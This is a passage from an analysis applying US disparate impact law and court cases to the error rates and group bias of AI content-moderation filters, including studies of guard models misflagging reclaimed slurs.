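To complete the first step of a disparate impact claim, a plaintiff must show what caused the gap, even if it is large and significant. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were not white, while most of its other workers were. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the plaintiffs had to show which parts of the hiring process had caused it. The justices feared that employers would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid liability for innocent imbalances. Congress kept this requirement in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel emphasises, and under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* an employer who shows that a practice does not cause the gap does not have to justify it.

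The Supreme Court had already considered a multi-stage process in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees could compete for promotion, and Black candidates failed it more often than white candidates. Overall, the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Court ruled that this result did not excuse the test, because the law also protects the individuals the test excluded.

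The cause of a gap is often easier to isolate in a filter than in a hiring decision, because an engineer can run the same clips through a filter again with one part changed, while an employer can't interview the same applicants again with one question removed. This does not work for every part. When Subasi and Chudziak replaced the video with a blank frame, the filter blocked every clip, so the gap between groups disappeared only because the filter no longer distinguished harmless clips from harmful ones.

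### The 64-piece cap

A limit on text length attracted the researchers' attention. MTikGuard's text model reads words as fragments called word pieces, and the filter discards everything after the first 64. The training code set this cap by default, without reference to language, but the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4 per cent of its text, compared with 76.2 per cent for the median English clip.

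This comparison could use all the clips in both languages because it does not require judging which ones are harmless. The gap was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042 after correction for the four tests the researchers ran on the cap. The result is fragile, because also correcting for the six comparisons of error rates would have raised the p-value to about 0.13.

Subasi and Chudziak attribute the gap to the way the model splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9 per cent more word pieces per character. But that difference is too small to explain most of the gap, because the median English clip would still keep about 71 per cent of its text if it needed 6.9 per cent more pieces. The rest of the gap suggests that the Vietnamese clips also contained more text. The researchers found no significant difference in the amount of text (p = 0.18), but this does not show that the amounts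 were equal. A model that split Vietnamese more efficiently would therefore close only about a quarter of the gap, whereas a higher cap would help with both causes.

In a further test, a simple classifier could identify a clip's language group from the text model's internal features much better than chance, but not from the video model's. This test is less informative, because any model that reads two languages would probably encode the difference between them, and doing so does not mean that the filter treats either language worse.

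The cap would be a suitable "particular practice" for a disparate impact claim if it caused wrongful blocks, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown this. Their other results suggest its effect may be small. When they removed all the speech, or all the on-screen text, no group's error rate moved by more than about two points. This evidence is indirect because they never removed both together, and removing one leaves more room under the cap for the other. *Teal* does not make up for the missing proof either. The written test in that case kept people out of the competition, but a clip that loses half its text may still get the right label.

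The researchers propose retraining the filter with a larger cap. An auditor could then run the same clips through both versions and count how many decisions changed in each language. Because each clip would be compared with itself, differences in content between Vietnamese and English clips would matter much less than in the original audit. The researchers would also need to retrain the filter a few times with the original cap, since two training runs can produce different decisions even with identical settings.

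Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment on a commercial service, because they usually get only a score and can't change the parts that produced it. The operator could run it, or could give an auditor the decisions along with the text before and after the cap. An audit standard that required only final error rates would give the operator no reason to keep those records.

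## Reclaimed slurs and the business-necessity defence

An employer whose hiring practice causes a gap between groups can defend the practice as a business necessity. The operator of a safety filter could make a similar case for blocking slurs, because slurs hurt people. But members of some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and now use the words among themselves to express pride or friendship. Whether a filter is wrong to block a sentence containing a slur therefore depends partly on who wrote it, since an insult from a stranger can be a joke from a friend, and the filter usually has only the text.

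### Posts by gender-queer authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, started with tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They selected those that used a slur without apparent hostility but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight slurs in turn. These ranged from "queer", one of the LGBTQ slurs people are least likely to find offensive, to words that remain taboo.

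Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts, with two reading each one. They assessed each text once as if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an insider) and once as if the author did not (an outsider). They labelled 15.5 per cent of the texts harmful if an insider had written them, and 82.4 per cent if an outsider had. The instructions account for some of this difference, because nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including the pejorative use of a slur, applied only to outsiders.

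The researchers then gave the texts to five models, including three general-purpose language models that are now long out of date. The table shows how these three did on insiders' texts, first with no information about the author, and then with four worked examples and a statement that an insider had written the text. The last column is an estimate based on the other figures and the annotators' judgement that 15.5 per cent of texts were harmful.

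| Model | Information given | Flags that were correct | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 18% | 97% | 81% |
| | Author and examples | 31% | 90% | 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | None | 19% | 90% | 70% |
| | Author and examples | 40% | 78% | 21% |
| Mistral | None | 24% | 65% | 38% |
| | Author and examples | 32% | 28% | 11% |

Telling a model that an insider had written the text made little difference without the examples. When the examples were included, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged far fewer harmless texts and still caught most of the harmful ones. Mistral also flagged fewer harmless texts, but it missed 72 per cent of the harmful ones, so it had mostly become more lenient. Some models found information about outsiders easier to use. LLaMA 2 caught 80 per cent of the harmful texts when told that an outsider had written them,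 up from 54 per cent.

Dorn and colleagues also examined 464 texts whose wording showed the author to be an insider, for example by saying "some of us". At most 8 per cent of the language models' flags on these texts were correct when the models had no other information about the author, and the researchers concluded that the models did even worse on this set. But that share falls automatically when few texts are harmful, and the published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were. The figures also imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60 per cent of the harmless texts in this set, compared with 81 per cent overall, so the insider wording may have reduced its errors.

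### Disagreement among insiders

Insiders disagree about how to label the posts, so their labels do not settle which blocks are errors. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, and asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about the slur that targets their own community. Twenty-one people completed the task, although the study gives conflicting counts of annotators for the f-word and for the b-word. The researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, gave them no training and did not seek a representative sample.

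The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high. The highest value for any question was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs when annotators judged whether a moderation model should report an insider's post as hate speech.

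Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In other posts, the f-word meant cigarettes or the b-word meant a dog. Personal history also mattered. One transgender annotator said in an interview that the f-word belonged more to gay men, which made the annotator an outsider to the word too.

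Alpha can also be close to zero when people mostly agree. For the n-word, alpha was −0.06 on whether to report an outsider's post. If nearly everyone would report such posts, the answers may vary too little for alpha to reflect that agreement.

The annotators in the 2024 study agreed much more often. They gave the same verdict on 83 per cent of texts when told to assume the writer was an insider, and on 69.5 per cent when told to assume an outsider. They had a written definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues wanted people's own judgements. A detailed definition makes labels more consistent, but whoever writes it also decides many of those labels.

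Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' views with Perspective's scores for attacks on identity. They calculated the average distance between the score, from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post. For posts with the n-word, the distance was 0.42 when the author was an insider and 0.14 when the author was an outsider. Perspective gave all these posts a score of at least 0.40, so in effect it scored all of them as if the author were an outsider. For the f-word, the two distances were almost the same, and for the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' views of posts by insiders.

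### Language models as moderators

A later audit, *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test newer systems. Four were moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four were general-purpose language models. Perspective served as a baseline. Each post's reference label was the annotators' majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed.

Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with extra instructions. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its makers designed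 it for conversations between people and chatbots, not for social media.

Except for WildGuard's, these results depend heavily on the labels. The annotators assumed that each post's author was an insider, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so, so the models and the annotators were answering different questions. The audit also counted every post that was not a reclaimed use as derogatory, even though some of those posts were about cigarettes or dogs. The systems agreed least with the labels for the n-word, but the annotators also agreed least with each other on that word. Their alpha for whether a use of it was reclaimed was −0.025. No system could be expected to match these majority votes, since a few different annotators might have reversed them.

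The extra instructions defined reclaimed and derogatory uses and told the models to assume the author was an insider. These instructions brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the labels, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Since the prompt added the definitions and the author's identity together, the audit can't show which mattered. The models that wrote explanations repeated the new definitions whichever verdict they gave. The Omni-Moderation results include such explanations, but OpenAI's public service returns only flags and scores, so the results may not apply to the service developers use.

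ShieldGemma is a Google model that judges text against a written policy, to which the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word, the score fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. The statement therefore worked largely like a higher threshold, reducing wrongful blocks but also making the model more likely to miss real abuse.

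### No error rate without labels

Counting a filter's wrongful blocks requires deciding which texts are harmless. For reclaimed slurs, a small change in the question put to annotators can reverse that decision. When Chance and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing about the author, they described the slur as derogatory in 58.5 per cent of their answers. When the same annotators assumed the author was an insider, the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59 per cent of the posts. If a filter blocked all 300 posts, roughly 42 per cent of its blocks would be wrongful by the first set of answers and 59 per cent by the second.

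The invented filter from the start of this report shows how sensitive the rate is to the labels. It blocked 80 of the 800 harmless texts about group B and 160 of the 200 harmful ones. Suppose new annotators change 100 of the 1,000 labels while the filter's decisions stay the same.

| Labels that change | Harmless texts | Harmless texts blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80 | 10% |
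| 100 blocked texts, from harmful to harmless | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| A random tenth of all labels | 740 | 88 | 11.9% |
| All 80 wrongly blocked texts and 20 others, from harmless to harmful | 700 | 0 | 0% |

Group B's rate of wrongful blocks can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 20 per cent. Group A's rate was 5 per cent, so group B could appear to be wrongly blocked four times as often, or never. Random labelling mistakes have a limited effect on this comparison. Disagreement over labels distorts it more when concentrated in the blocked texts, which is likely with slurs because the filter and the annotators are reacting to the same word.

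An auditor could drop the disputed texts, as Dorn and colleagues did with 88 that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the audit then leaves out the posts that are hardest to judge. Publishing the error rate under several labelling rules, such as majority vote and unanimity, would be more informative. An audit standard should settle who labels the posts, and what they assume about the author, before anyone runs the filter, so that an operator can't choose labels to get the error rate it wants.

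### What an employer has to prove

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer must show that a test has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and that Duke Power's belief that its tests would improve the workforce was not enough.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows what better evidence would look like. A paper mill in North Carolina required applicants for skilled jobs to pass two general ability tests, and had adopted the national norm as the pass mark for one of them. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. The officials compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with supervisors' opinions about who "did a better job".

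The Court rejected the study. The scores matched the supervisors' rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others, and nobody had analysed the skills each job required. The supervisors had no clear standard, so nobody could know what their rankings measured. The study also covered experienced and almost entirely white workers, while the company gave the tests to younger applicants, many of whom were not white. The federal guidelines of the time called for separate results for minority and non-minority groups wherever feasible. In a footnote, the Court warned that judges should look very carefully at a study conducted just before a trial and controlled by an interested party.

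The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the lighter standard that the U.S. Supreme Court had set in *Wards Cove*. According to the extract in Open Casebook, one of the Act's stated purposes was to codify business necessity as the Court had explained it in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. *Albemarle* is one of those decisions.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies*, part of the 1978 Guidelines, covers three kinds of validation study. Criterion-related validation is the most relevant to filters. It uses data to show that test scores predict something important about how people do the job. Under the technical standards, any study should be based on a review of the job (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). Another part of the Guidelines is headed "No Assumption of Validity" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

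The Office of Legal Counsel would replace validation with its rational-purpose test. It reasons that if an employer has a reasonable explanation for a practice, a court has less cause to suspect a discriminatory motive. Even WildGuard would pass this test, although it blocked all the reclaimed uses in the audit.

The Office's reading of the statute is hard to reconcile with a law that codified decisions such as *Albemarle*, though the Office points out that Title VII does not define business necessity. Whoever is right about the law, the Office's standard is of little use in an audit, because an innocent motive is no evidence that a filter blocks the right posts. The Office's complaint about cost does apply to audits, however. A small forum that could not afford a validation study might stop filtering slurs altogether.

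### Validating a filter

To validate a filter, an operator would first have to say which harm a block prevents, such as distress to the person insulted, offence to other readers, or the loss of advertisers who don't want to appear beside the word. Each harm calls for different labels, because a joke between friends may distress nobody and still put off an advertiser. The advertiser's reaction is a doubtful justification if it stems from a dislike of how Black or gay people talk. Even the Office of Legal Counsel treats an employment decision that follows customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination.

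If the filter's purpose is to remove hate speech, the best label in the 2026 data is probably whether annotators would want a model to report the post. *Policy Over Purpose* instead used the question about reclamation, which is less direct because an insider can use a slur in a way that is neither proud nor friendly without anyone wanting a filter to intervene.

The operator would then have to show that the filter's score predicts this harm, and the 2024 study suggests that this could fail badly. When GPT-3.5 had no information about the author, 18 per cent of its flags on insiders' texts were correct, compared with 15.5 per cent for flags placed at random. For outsiders' texts, the published scores imply that about 82 per cent were correct, which is no better than random. Dorn and colleagues also found that the choice of slur explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in the language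 models' scores when the models had no information about the author, but at most 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' labels.

This was an unusually hard test, since every text contained a slur and came from a template that Detoxify had rated as toxic. The same models might have predicted harm quite well in ordinary traffic, where most posts contain no slur. But under *Albemarle*, an employer can use a test validated for one job for another only if the jobs do not differ significantly. By analogy, good results on general traffic would not justify blocking reclaimed slurs, and a study of chatbot prompts would not justify using WildGuard on social media. Leaving the threshold at its default of 0.5 would not validate it either, just as copying the national norm did not validate the paper mill's pass mark.

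Finally, the operator would have to show that the score predicts harm equally well for each group. This differs from requiring equal false positive rates. The invented filter blocked 125 texts about group A, of which 80 were harmful, and 240 about group B, of which 160 were harmful. Its blocks were therefore correct 64 per cent of the time for group A and 67 per cent for group B, yet it blocked harmless texts about group B at twice the rate of those about group A. The two measures differ because more of the texts about group B are harmful.

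In a legal style of audit, the gap in false positive rates between groups is the adverse impact that the operator has to justify. Showing that blocks are equally accurate across groups is part of the justification, because it means the filter is not relying on weaker evidence against one group. It can't be the whole justification, since a filter could be equally inaccurate for everyone.

### The case for blocking slurs anyway

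An operator could reasonably argue that slurs are a special case. They do harm, often to the same people whose reclaimed uses the filter blocks. The text alone rarely reveals who is speaking, and anyone can pretend to be an insider. An operator could try to infer each author's race or sexuality, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. ShieldGemma's scores also showed that an exception for reclaimed language can let more abuse through. When insiders can't agree on a post, blocking it may seem the cautious choice.

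How strong this argument is depends on who uses the service. Let *p* be the share of posts with slurs that are harmful, *H* the damage done by letting a harmful post through, and *C* the damage done by blocking a harmless one. Blocking all such posts does less damage than blocking none when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

*H* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

The table applies this to the 2024 study's figures, in which 15.5 per cent of insiders' texts and 82.4 per cent of outsiders' texts were harmful. The numbers are only illustrative because they rest on the assumption that insiders and outsiders write similar texts, which is probably not quite true.

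| Share of posts with slurs that insiders write | Share that are harmful | How many times worse a missed harmful post must be than a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.2 |
| Half | 49% | 1.0 |
| Nine tenths | 22% | 3.5 |
| All | 15.5% | 5.5 |

Blocking every post that contains a slur is easy to defend on a public forum where people outside the targeted group write most of those posts. To defend the same rule in a support group for transgender people, the operator would have to argue that missing one harmful post is several times as bad as silencing a harmless one. That might be true of a threat, but it is harder to believe of a rude joke. The operator can treat the two settings differently without profiling anybody, because this doesn't depend on who wrote each post.

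An operator who argues that the text lacks the context needed to tell abuse from friendship is also admitting that the filter can't be validated for these posts, because no score based on the text could reliably predict the difference. The operator would then have to defend the block as a precaution. A precaution can be necessary, but the operator should produce evidence about the harm, such as how often people on that service use the word to attack others. Under *Griggs*, a general belief that blocking slurs makes a service safer would not be enough. Even good evidence would leave open whether another method could protect people as well with fewer wrongful blocks.

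## Filters in American courts: a Missouri school district and the YouTube suits

In 2012 a federal judge ordered a Missouri school district to stop using a web filter that blocked sites supportive of gay and transgender people. Two groups of YouTube creators later sued Google over automated restrictions on their videos, and both lost in 2023. None of the judges applied a disparate impact test, but the cases show what evidence about a filter's errors can convince a judge, and how little American law helps people when a private company blocks their harmless posts.

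### How Camdenton's filter sorted websites

The Camdenton R-III School District built its filter around URL Blacklist, a free product that sorts websites into lists by subject. The district blocked the lists for advertisements, pornography, "mixed adult" and sexuality. It said it did so to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which requires schools to keep pupils from seeing images that are obscene, child pornography or harmful to minors.

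In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri traced the filter's errors to DMOZ, a directory in which volunteers catalogued informative websites. DMOZ kept its "sexuality" category separate from its "gay, lesbian, and bisexual" category, which covered subjects such as history, law, politics and religion, but URL Blacklist put more than 99 per cent of the sites in both categories on its sexuality list. It generally put sites hostile to gay and transgender people on its religion list, which the district did not block, but it put Evangelicals Concerned, a supportive religious site, on the sexuality list.

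The plaintiffs were a pupil and four organisations with supportive websites, including PFLAG, a group for the families and friends of gay people. They identified 41 supportive sites that the filter blocked and tested them on five other filters designed for schools, none of which blocked any of the sites.

Their expert witness, David Hinkle, had developed a rival product called CIPAFilter. He tested it and URL Blacklist on 500 sexually explicit sites. URL Blacklist let through 150 and CIPAFilter 16, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites* (2012). CIPAFilter also classified only 2.4 per cent of the sites on the sexuality list as material that CIPA prohibits.

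Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs chose the 41 sites because the filter blocked them, so those sites cannot show how often it blocked supportive sites in general. The 2.4 per cent figure is based on classifications by a competitor's product, not by human readers. The opinion is also inconsistent about whether the 150 misses were by the sexuality list or by URL Blacklist as a whole. If Hinkle tested only the sexuality list, the district's full filter, which included a separate pornography list, would probably have missed fewer.

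The DMOZ figure is much stronger because it covers a whole category of sites, compiled for another purpose by people with no stake in the case. The filter blocked over 99 per cent of them, so the pass rate was below 1 per cent, and this is one of the few filters that would easily fail the four-fifths rule. The opinion gives no pass rate for hostile sites, but the filter would fail as long as more than about 1.25 per cent of them got through.

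### The district's defences

The district listed a few supportive sites that its filter did not block. Judge Laughrey was not persuaded, because the district offered no evidence of the sites' quality and the filter missed so much pornography that it could have missed these sites by accident too.

The district also relied on its procedure for unblocking sites. In five or six years it had received about 2,000 requests and granted around 80 per cent of them, each within 24 hours. It had therefore agreed about 1,600 times that a blocked site was suitable, although people presumably asked only for sites they thought they could defend. The judge found that the procedure burdened one side of a debate, since only pupils looking for supportive sites had to ask and wait. Pupils were told on the request form to enter their school username. The pupil who sued, under the name Jane Doe, feared that a request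 would expose her to more taunting. Barbara Stripling, who directed New York City's school library services, testified that pupils who have to ask permission feel stigmatised even when the request is anonymous, and that they "can't know what sites are unavailable if they're blocked".

Finally, the district argued that turning off the sexuality list, which the plaintiffs had not asked for, would expose children to pornography. Judge Laughrey pointed out that the district could add DMOZ's gay, lesbian and bisexual sites to its list of permitted sites, except any that CIPA prohibits, or buy one of the other filters. A commercial filter would presumably cost more than a free one, but about a thousand school districts already used CIPAFilter, and Camdenton gave no evidence that it could not afford to. On Hinkle's figures, switching filters would also have blocked more pornography.

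She gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as configured and barred any replacement that discriminated against supportive sites. Her order was a preliminary injunction, so its findings would not have bound a later trial. The ACLU announced in *Court Orders Missouri School District to Stop Censoring LGBT Websites* that the district would switch to a filter that blocked pornography without discriminating.

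### Viewpoint discrimination by a public body

The plaintiffs claimed that a public body had violated the First Amendment by favouring one viewpoint over another. They did not bring a disparate impact claim, and the filter's unequal treatment of the two sides was only part of their case. Judge Laughrey also found that the district had discriminated on purpose, even though URL Blacklist's own bias might have been an error.

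She had several reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sent the district two letters explaining the problem, and the district had unblocked only the four sites named in them. It had kept a filter that was bad at the one thing the district claimed to want it for. The filter fell short of librarians' professional standards because it had no clear criteria and its creator used the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian". There was also direct evidence, since a school board member had expressed concern about pupils reaching "websites saying it's okay to be gay".

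Much of this evidence would fit the three steps of a disparate impact case. The DMOZ figure shows the disparity, the missed pornography weakens the claim that the filter was necessary, and the other filters are less discriminatory alternatives. The district's refusal to adopt a better filter could have decided such a case without any finding about motive. In the Missouri case, the refusal served mainly as evidence of motive and as proof that the district had not chosen a narrow enough means to its end.

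Viewpoint law can also permit overblocking that an error-rate audit would detect. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made public libraries filter out pornography, and the lead opinion required only that excluding a category of material be reasonable. Judge Laughrey wrote that she would have used this lenient standard if Camdenton had excluded every site on gay and transgender issues, whether supportive or hostile. A guard model that blocked any sentence containing the word "transgender" would therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that blocked only supportive sentences, though it would wrongly block more text.

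### The claims against YouTube

YouTube's Restricted Mode is an optional setting that hides videos the company's algorithm has tagged as unsuitable for some audiences. A school might turn it on for its pupils. YouTube can also demonetise a video, which stops the creator from earning money from it.

A group of LGBTQ+ creators sued in August 2019, alleging that YouTube restricted or demonetised their videos while leaving similar videos by other people alone. They said it restricted some videos on innocuous subjects such as drinking tea. They sought to represent more than 200 million YouTube users, including an LGBTQ+ subclass of at least 9.33 million, and asked for more than a billion dollars, but they gave no error rate. In *Divino Group LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that it was "unclear precisely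 how often the alleged improper restriction of video content occurs". The complaint indicated that YouTube had not restricted or demonetised all of the plaintiffs' videos.

Kimberly Carleste Newman and other Black and Hispanic creators brought a similar suit in June 2020. MediaPost reported their claim that YouTube suppressed or demonetised videos with titles such as "black lives matter" and "racism". They also alleged that a Google employee had admitted at a 2017 meeting that the algorithm discriminated against certain groups, which Google denied. Their main statistical evidence was a chart comparing about thirty of their restricted videos with unrestricted videos by white creators.

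The law firm behind both suits had earlier represented Prager University, a conservative video producer that also objected to Restricted Mode. In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that he suspected the firm of using more sympathetic plaintiffs to win precedents that conservatives could use later. Instead, the firm's defeat in the Prager case weakened the later suits, because the Ninth Circuit had held in 2020 that YouTube is not a government body and so the First Amendment does not restrict what it removes.

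| Claim | LGBTQ+ creators (*Divino*) | Black and Hispanic creators (*Newman*) |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Failed: YouTube is a private company | Failed for the same reason |
| Section 1981 (race discrimination in contracts) | Not made | Failed: no plausible allegation of intent |
| California's Unruh Act | Plausible, but barred by Section 230 | Failed: no plausible allegation of intent |
| Contract, or the duty of good faith under it | Failed: the promise came after the suit | Failed: no plausible breach |
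| Final dismissal | July 2023 | August 2023 |

Neither dismissal appears to have led to an appellate ruling. In January 2023, Judge DeMarchi had refused to let the *Divino* plaintiffs appeal early on Section 230, because the appeals court might have had to review the same facts twice.

### Laws that require intent

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that it covers only intentional discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a dispute over Comcast's refusal to carry a Black entrepreneur's channels, the Court added that a plaintiff must show the loss would not have happened but for race.

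In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2022), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the creators had not plausibly alleged intent to discriminate, even with the chart and further details of the 2017 meeting.

A word-swap test would give a plaintiff better evidence than a chart does that a particular word caused the algorithm to penalise a video. But a white teacher's video about racism contains the same words as a Black creator's. If the algorithm penalises the topic whoever discusses it, Black creators may suffer more because they discuss it more often. That is a disparate impact, which Section 1981 does not cover, and the developers may never have wanted it.

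California's Unruh Act forbids businesses to discriminate on many grounds, including race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but it too usually requires intent. *Martinez v. Cot’n Wash* concerned a retail website that did not fully work with the screen-reading software blind people use. The plaintiff alleged that the company had deliberately kept the site inaccessible, but the California Court of Appeal held that he had not alleged enough facts to show discriminatory intent. The Act requires such intent unless the business has violated federal disability law, and the court found no such violation. In Camdenton, by contrast, Judge Laughrey treated the district's continued use of the filter after a warning as evidence of intent, though she also had the board member's remarks to consider.

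A tool can lose the benefit of this rule if it uses a protected characteristic directly. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, the plaintiff alleged that women and older people did not receive insurance advertisements because Facebook's system relied heavily on gender and age. The trial court considered the tools neutral, with a disproportionate impact, but the appeal court held that such tools "are not facially neutral", as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports in *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*. By that reasoning, a filter that looked up each user's sex or race would be open to challenge, while one that had learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse would probably count as neutral.

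The *Divino* plaintiffs did get past the intent requirement. Judge DeMarchi called their allegations of intentional discrimination "very thin" (quoted in Goldman 2022, *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*), but found them sufficient at that stage, when a judge has to assume that the facts alleged are true. She relied on an incident involving a call centre, the comparisons with other people's videos, and the restrictions on harmless videos. Goldman objects that plaintiffs can always find inconsistencies in a collection as large as YouTube's, because moderators are bound to make mistakes. His objection is sound for hand-picked examples but weaker against error rates, since ordinary mistakes should affect comparable groups about equally.

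Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most public schools and universities. Federal agencies wrote rules under it that also prohibited unjustified disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules. A student suing under Title VI because a university's filter wrongly blocked Spanish far more often than English would therefore have to prove intentional discrimination. The ruling left agencies to enforce the disparate impact rules, and the Justice Department has since removed its own rules.

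Some state and foreign laws judge services by their effects without requiring intent.

### YouTube's promise of equal treatment

By 2023 both suits depended on a statement in YouTube's Community Guidelines that the company applied its rules "to everyone equally—regardless of the subject or the creator's background". In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this could be an enforceable promise, although YouTube argued that it only described how moderation works.

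The *Divino* plaintiffs lost because YouTube added the promise between August and November 2021, two years after they sued. The most plausible examples in *Newman* also predated the promise, since earlier versions of the complaint showed that YouTube had restricted those videos in 2020.

Even without that problem, unequal error rates might not have been a breach. Judge Chhabria wrote that YouTube had promised to avoid "identity-based differential treatment", not that its algorithm would never make mistakes. This promise is closer to a ban on disparate treatment than to one on disparate impact. A company that published a maximum gap in false positive rates would make a more precise promise, and users might have a contract claim if it exceeded that limit. This risk could discourage companies from publicly adopting audit standards. Goldman (2023), in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit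 Against YouTube*, wrote that YouTube's lawyers should have deleted the sentence containing the promise.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is best known for protecting services that leave harmful posts up, but courts also apply it when services take posts down.

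Judge DeMarchi used the Ninth Circuit's three-part test. YouTube runs an online service, the plaintiffs objected to decisions that publishers normally make (removing, restricting or demonetising videos), and the videos came from users. The plaintiffs argued that YouTube's algorithms did the moderating, but they alleged no facts showing that the algorithms had contributed any content. The judge also held that a separate clause, Section 230(c)(2)(B), covers Restricted Mode. That clause protects tools that let other people restrict access to material. A company that sells a safety filter to schools or websites could make a similar argument.

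The creators asked her to reconsider after the Fourth Circuit read Section 230 more narrowly in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), a suit by job seekers against a company that sold background reports. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 applies only if the claim would make a service liable for passing on information with improper content. The creators argued that nothing was wrong with the content of their videos and that their complaint was about discrimination.

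This is a reasonable reading of a law about treating services as publishers, but Judge DeMarchi of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it in *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al* (2023). She noted that *Henderson* did not bind her and had expressly left open what happens when a service decides not to publish something. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions did bind her, had written that any activity that "can be boiled down to deciding whether to exclude material" from users is immune.

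The immunity is very broad on this view. Judge DeMarchi dismissed the claim even though she had already found it plausible that YouTube discriminated intentionally, so better statistics would not have changed the outcome.

Facebook lost its Section 230 defence in *Liapes* because the appeal court considered it partly responsible for the content of the discriminatory advertisements. A filter that only blocks or passes other people's text does not contribute to its content, so this exception to Section 230 would rarely help someone whose post the filter blocked.

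### A platform's own speech

A legislature could try to require equal error rates, but platforms would argue that their moderation is speech. The Supreme Court partly accepted this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views.

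The majority did not decide how this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett considered a case closer to guard models, in which a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and leave it to determine which posts are hateful. She was unsure whether a person has then made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects.

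A wrongful block has a weak claim to protection as speech. If a company forbids hate speech and its filter blocks a sentence about Ramadan, the company has not expressed an opinion about Ramadan, and a rule requiring it to correct the error would help it apply its own standards. The company could reply that setting the filter's threshold is an editorial choice about how much harmless speech to block in order to stop abuse. It could also object that annotators often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a regulator who imposed one set of labels would be deciding what counts as hateful.

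Goldman saw another possible defence in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. In his view, the *Divino* plaintiffs were trying to make YouTube express their content. The comparison is imperfect, because the designer would have had to write the sites herself, while YouTube hosts videos made by other people.

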